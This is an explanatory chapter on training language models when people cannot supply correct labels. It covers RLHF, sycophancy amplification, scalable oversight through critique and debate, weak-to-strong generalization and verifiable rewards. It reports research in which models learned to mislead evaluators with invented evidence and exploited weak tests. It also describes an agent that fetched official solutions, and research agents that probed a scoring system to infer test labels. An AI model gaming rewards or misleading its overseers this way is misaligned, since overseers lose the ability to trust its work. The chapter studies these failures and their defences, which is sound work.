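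Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the dates. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the core requirements in place, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed their deadlines for the detailed technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

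In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical models as devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can be such a change. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

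The maker of a chest X-ray model could plan to retrain it each year on images from new hospitals, and commit to releasing a new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of tests. This would help the maker respond to distribution shift. But retraining can change which patients the model gets wrong, so radiologists who had learned when to doubt the old version would have to learn again. Testing the model alone would not detect this problem.

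## Training when people cannot supply the right answer

A label based on human judgement can be no better than that judgement, so supervised learning works less well as tasks become too hard for the people labelling the examples. Labels such as clicks and loan repayments are largely unaffected, because they are events that a company records. The problem matters a great deal for language models, because people now ask them for long programs and technical analyses that few labellers could write and many could not check.

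### From demonstrations to comparisons

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with a second quiz question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how developers usually train such a model further, first on demonstrations, then on people's preferences between answers, and then with rewards from a program that checks the result.

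Training on demonstrations is ordinary supervised learning, known here as supervised fine-tuning. Each input is an instruction, each label is a good response, and the loss is the same next-word loss as before, computed on the response. Google's translator learned in the same way, with a source sentence in place of the instruction. *Instella* (2025) describes a small open model fine-tuned on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and responses, with three passes through the data.

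Demonstrations require somebody who can produce a good answer, but choosing the better of two answers is often easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach an AI system some complex new behaviours.

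In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on demonstrations, then on people's rankings of its outputs. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

People cannot compare every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number $r$, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

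$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller chooses A is 73%. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the next training step lowers A's reward and raises B's. This is the spam filter's logistic loss, with the difference in rewards in place of the score $s$.

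If 73 of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B, training settles on a reward for A about 1 higher than the reward for B. The reward therefore measures how often people choose an answer, which is a proxy for how good the answer is.

The developers then use reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers, including Instella's, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers, and others replace the human judges with an AI judge.

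### Answers that only look right

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias among labellers into a strong bias in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

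Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and 60% of labellers prefer the answer that agrees. The learned reward for agreeing is then higher than the reward for correcting by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. After training, the share of answers that agree rises to 39% with $\beta = 1$, 76% with $\beta = 5$ and 96% with $\beta = 10$.

Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They also cite an account in which OpenAI blamed an unwanted change in its own model on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows the problem down, but each round helps less than the one before.

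Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest early test with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used questions about a long passage and programming problems, and knew the correct answers to both. They trained small language models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could write and run their own tests of the programs.

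| Task and reward used in training | Rise in share of answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward learned from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

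The answers themselves barely became more accurate. On the reading questions, the trained models defended wrong choices with invented evidence and more consistent arguments than before. On the programming problems, their code was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators look for. The evaluators therefore relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

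A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. But the evaluators made more mistakes on programs written after training than on those written before it, even though they spent slightly longer on them.

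Newer studies find the same pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. An AI judge can fail in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on maths problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The verdicts grew steadily more favourable, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

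On some subjects, even experts with plenty of time may not give usable labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed so much about chatbots' answers on mental health that a reward model would learn individual raters' habits as much as real differences in quality.

### Helping people judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Many of these methods use AI to help people judge the work, on the assumption that checking a specific claim is easier than judging a whole answer. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a program is correct can still run it on an input that an AI critic says will break it.

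Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher on a 100-point scale than when it heard only the proposer's defence, and it accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two pairs showed no improvement.

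The three successful pairs differed from the other two in that the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In the study, one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing, so the method would need less computation.

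Debate goes further than critique by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

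Debate made people more accurate, but they were still right only 58% of the time, when guessing between two statements would give 50%. Labels that unreliable would be a poor basis for training. Starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. Groups of people did better with weighted votes, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

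The Gemini experiment by Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training, when the model can learn to fool the judge. The same model solved each problem and then criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between using the AI judge alone and checking answers exactly. More importantly, accuracy did not fall as training continued. A developer without correct answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training.

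These benefits depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. But the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault, which may matter more on tasks that are harder to summarise than a maths solution.

A third kind of help is to split a task into smaller questions that a person can answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this and a simpler method with 416 people on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Without help, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and an AI model on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have been right on 78.0%.

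Both kinds of help reduced the number of AI errors that people corrected:

| Help given | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers, each with a reason | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People became more accurate where the AI was right, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The split tasks were a weaker test than they seem, because the AI had usually filled in the smaller answers already. On one set of questions it had filled in 96% of them, which left people to review its answers. The comparison was also not randomised.

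Two other studies suggest that the form of AI help matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants who saw an AI suggestion adopted it when it was wrong, but those who answered smaller questions themselves did not show the same over-reliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on a fact-checking model when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning. Showing them two opposing verdicts side by side seemed to reduce this. Help therefore looks safest when it gives people something to check without giving them the answer, although no method described here has worked across many kinds of task.

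### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

The second response is to train a capable model on flawed labels and study how well it learns from them. A model trained on a great deal of text may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels need only show which task people want. Researchers test this by having a small model supply the labels instead of people, on tasks where they can check the results against correct labels.

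The experiment has three measurements. The weak model's accuracy is the starting point. The strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels is the ceiling. The result of interest is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, so the strong model has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means it did no better than the weak model.

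Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a term to the loss that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels.

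The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task that matters most for training chatbots. A strong model trained on weak preference labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. It also tended to improve early in training and then get worse as it began to learn its supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a matching mathematical analysis, in which the weak model's quality limits the outcome and too much training makes the strong model overfit to the weak model's errors.

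AI agents have achieved the highest score so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR on a set of chat preferences, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

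The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to work out the correct label of a test item by submitting each possible answer and seeing which raised the score. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. The best method still worked when the researchers applied it to maths and programming data that the agents had not used, so part of the gain is genuine. But when they tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents' methods depended on features of the small models and data used to develop them.

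Burns and colleagues give two reasons a high performance gap recovered (PGR) may not carry over to people supervising a more capable system. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Today's models have also read many examples of people doing these tasks well, but no such examples exist for tasks beyond human ability.

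### When a model can exceed its labellers

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose labellers judge whether programs are correct, and are right 70% of the time because they misread some programs at random. Among similar programs, they will label 70% of the correct ones "correct", along with 30% of the faulty ones. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts those shares. With enough examples, a model that calls a program correct whenever its prediction is above 50% will therefore be right every time.

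Now suppose the labellers are again right about 70% of the programs, but the other 30% are faulty programs with tidy comments, which they always accept. The model learns to accept tidy faulty programs too, so it ends up 70% accurate. More labels of the same kind make it more confident but no more accurate.

Burns and colleagues ran this comparison with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal values. The classifiers were far more accurate than their labels when the label errors were random, but they hardly improved on equally accurate labels whose errors followed a pattern the classifiers could reproduce. In a related test, the researchers reversed the labels of the longest questions, and models quickly learned that error.

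Voting removes random mistakes but has the same limit. If a question is so misleading that each of eleven people is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 25% of the time, so collecting more opinions makes the label worse.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning for language models tolerates a good deal of error in the rewards. That is plausible when the errors are unrelated to how an answer is written. But the evidence from the reading questions and the Gemini judge concerns errors that the model could trigger, by inventing a quotation or sounding confident. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to such errors because the model produces the answers being scored, so a mistake that a judge would rarely make on ordinary answers becomes common once the model learns to trigger it. Developers can estimate which kind of error they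 have by asking experts to recheck a sample of high-scoring answers from late in training, where exploited errors are concentrated.

### Replacing the label with an automatic check

The third response is to have a program check the answers instead of people, where that is possible. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical recipe, in which this stage follows training on demonstrations and preference pairs. The tasks are school and competition maths problems, and instructions with requirements a program can verify. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, so the model can find methods its developers would not have thought of.

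For programming, the check is a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that developers widely regard tests as the most reliable reward and can generate them automatically in large numbers. Tests can still reject a correct solution, for example because it names a file differently from what they expect, or accept a wrong one because they miss a case. If a function should sort a list but the tests include only lists without repeated numbers, a program that sorts correctly but drops repeats passes every test, and training rewards it as highly as a correct one.

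Some models look for such gaps or find a way round the task. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that retrieves the official solution from the internet. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, an automatic check rewarded programs for passing only two simple tests, and people accepted more faulty programs after this training. Rewarding programs for passing the full set of tests, 34 on average, avoided most of this.

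Proof checkers leave less room for error. In a system such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules, so a wrong proof fails however persuasive it looks. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, but reading one statement is much less work than reading a proof of hundreds of pages. If someone formalises "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" but forgets to require that the numbers be prime, the checker will accept a trivial proof of the wrong theorem.

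A model can overfit its training problems even when every reward is correct. Kenton and colleagues found a wider gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones with the exact answer check than with the AI judge, though the exact check still gave the better model.

Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no such check. No program can decide whether a summary left out the important point or whether advice to a grieving friend was kind. Developers therefore combine methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a learned reward model for open-ended quality, where no exact check exists. Other developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as "mentions the deadline" and "cites the right clause", and have a language model mark an answer on each one. A person can check a mark for "mentions the deadline" in seconds, which makes errors easier to find than in a single overall score. The rubric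 is still a human judgement about what makes an answer good, and training on it does not reward the model for doing well on anything the rubric's writers left out.
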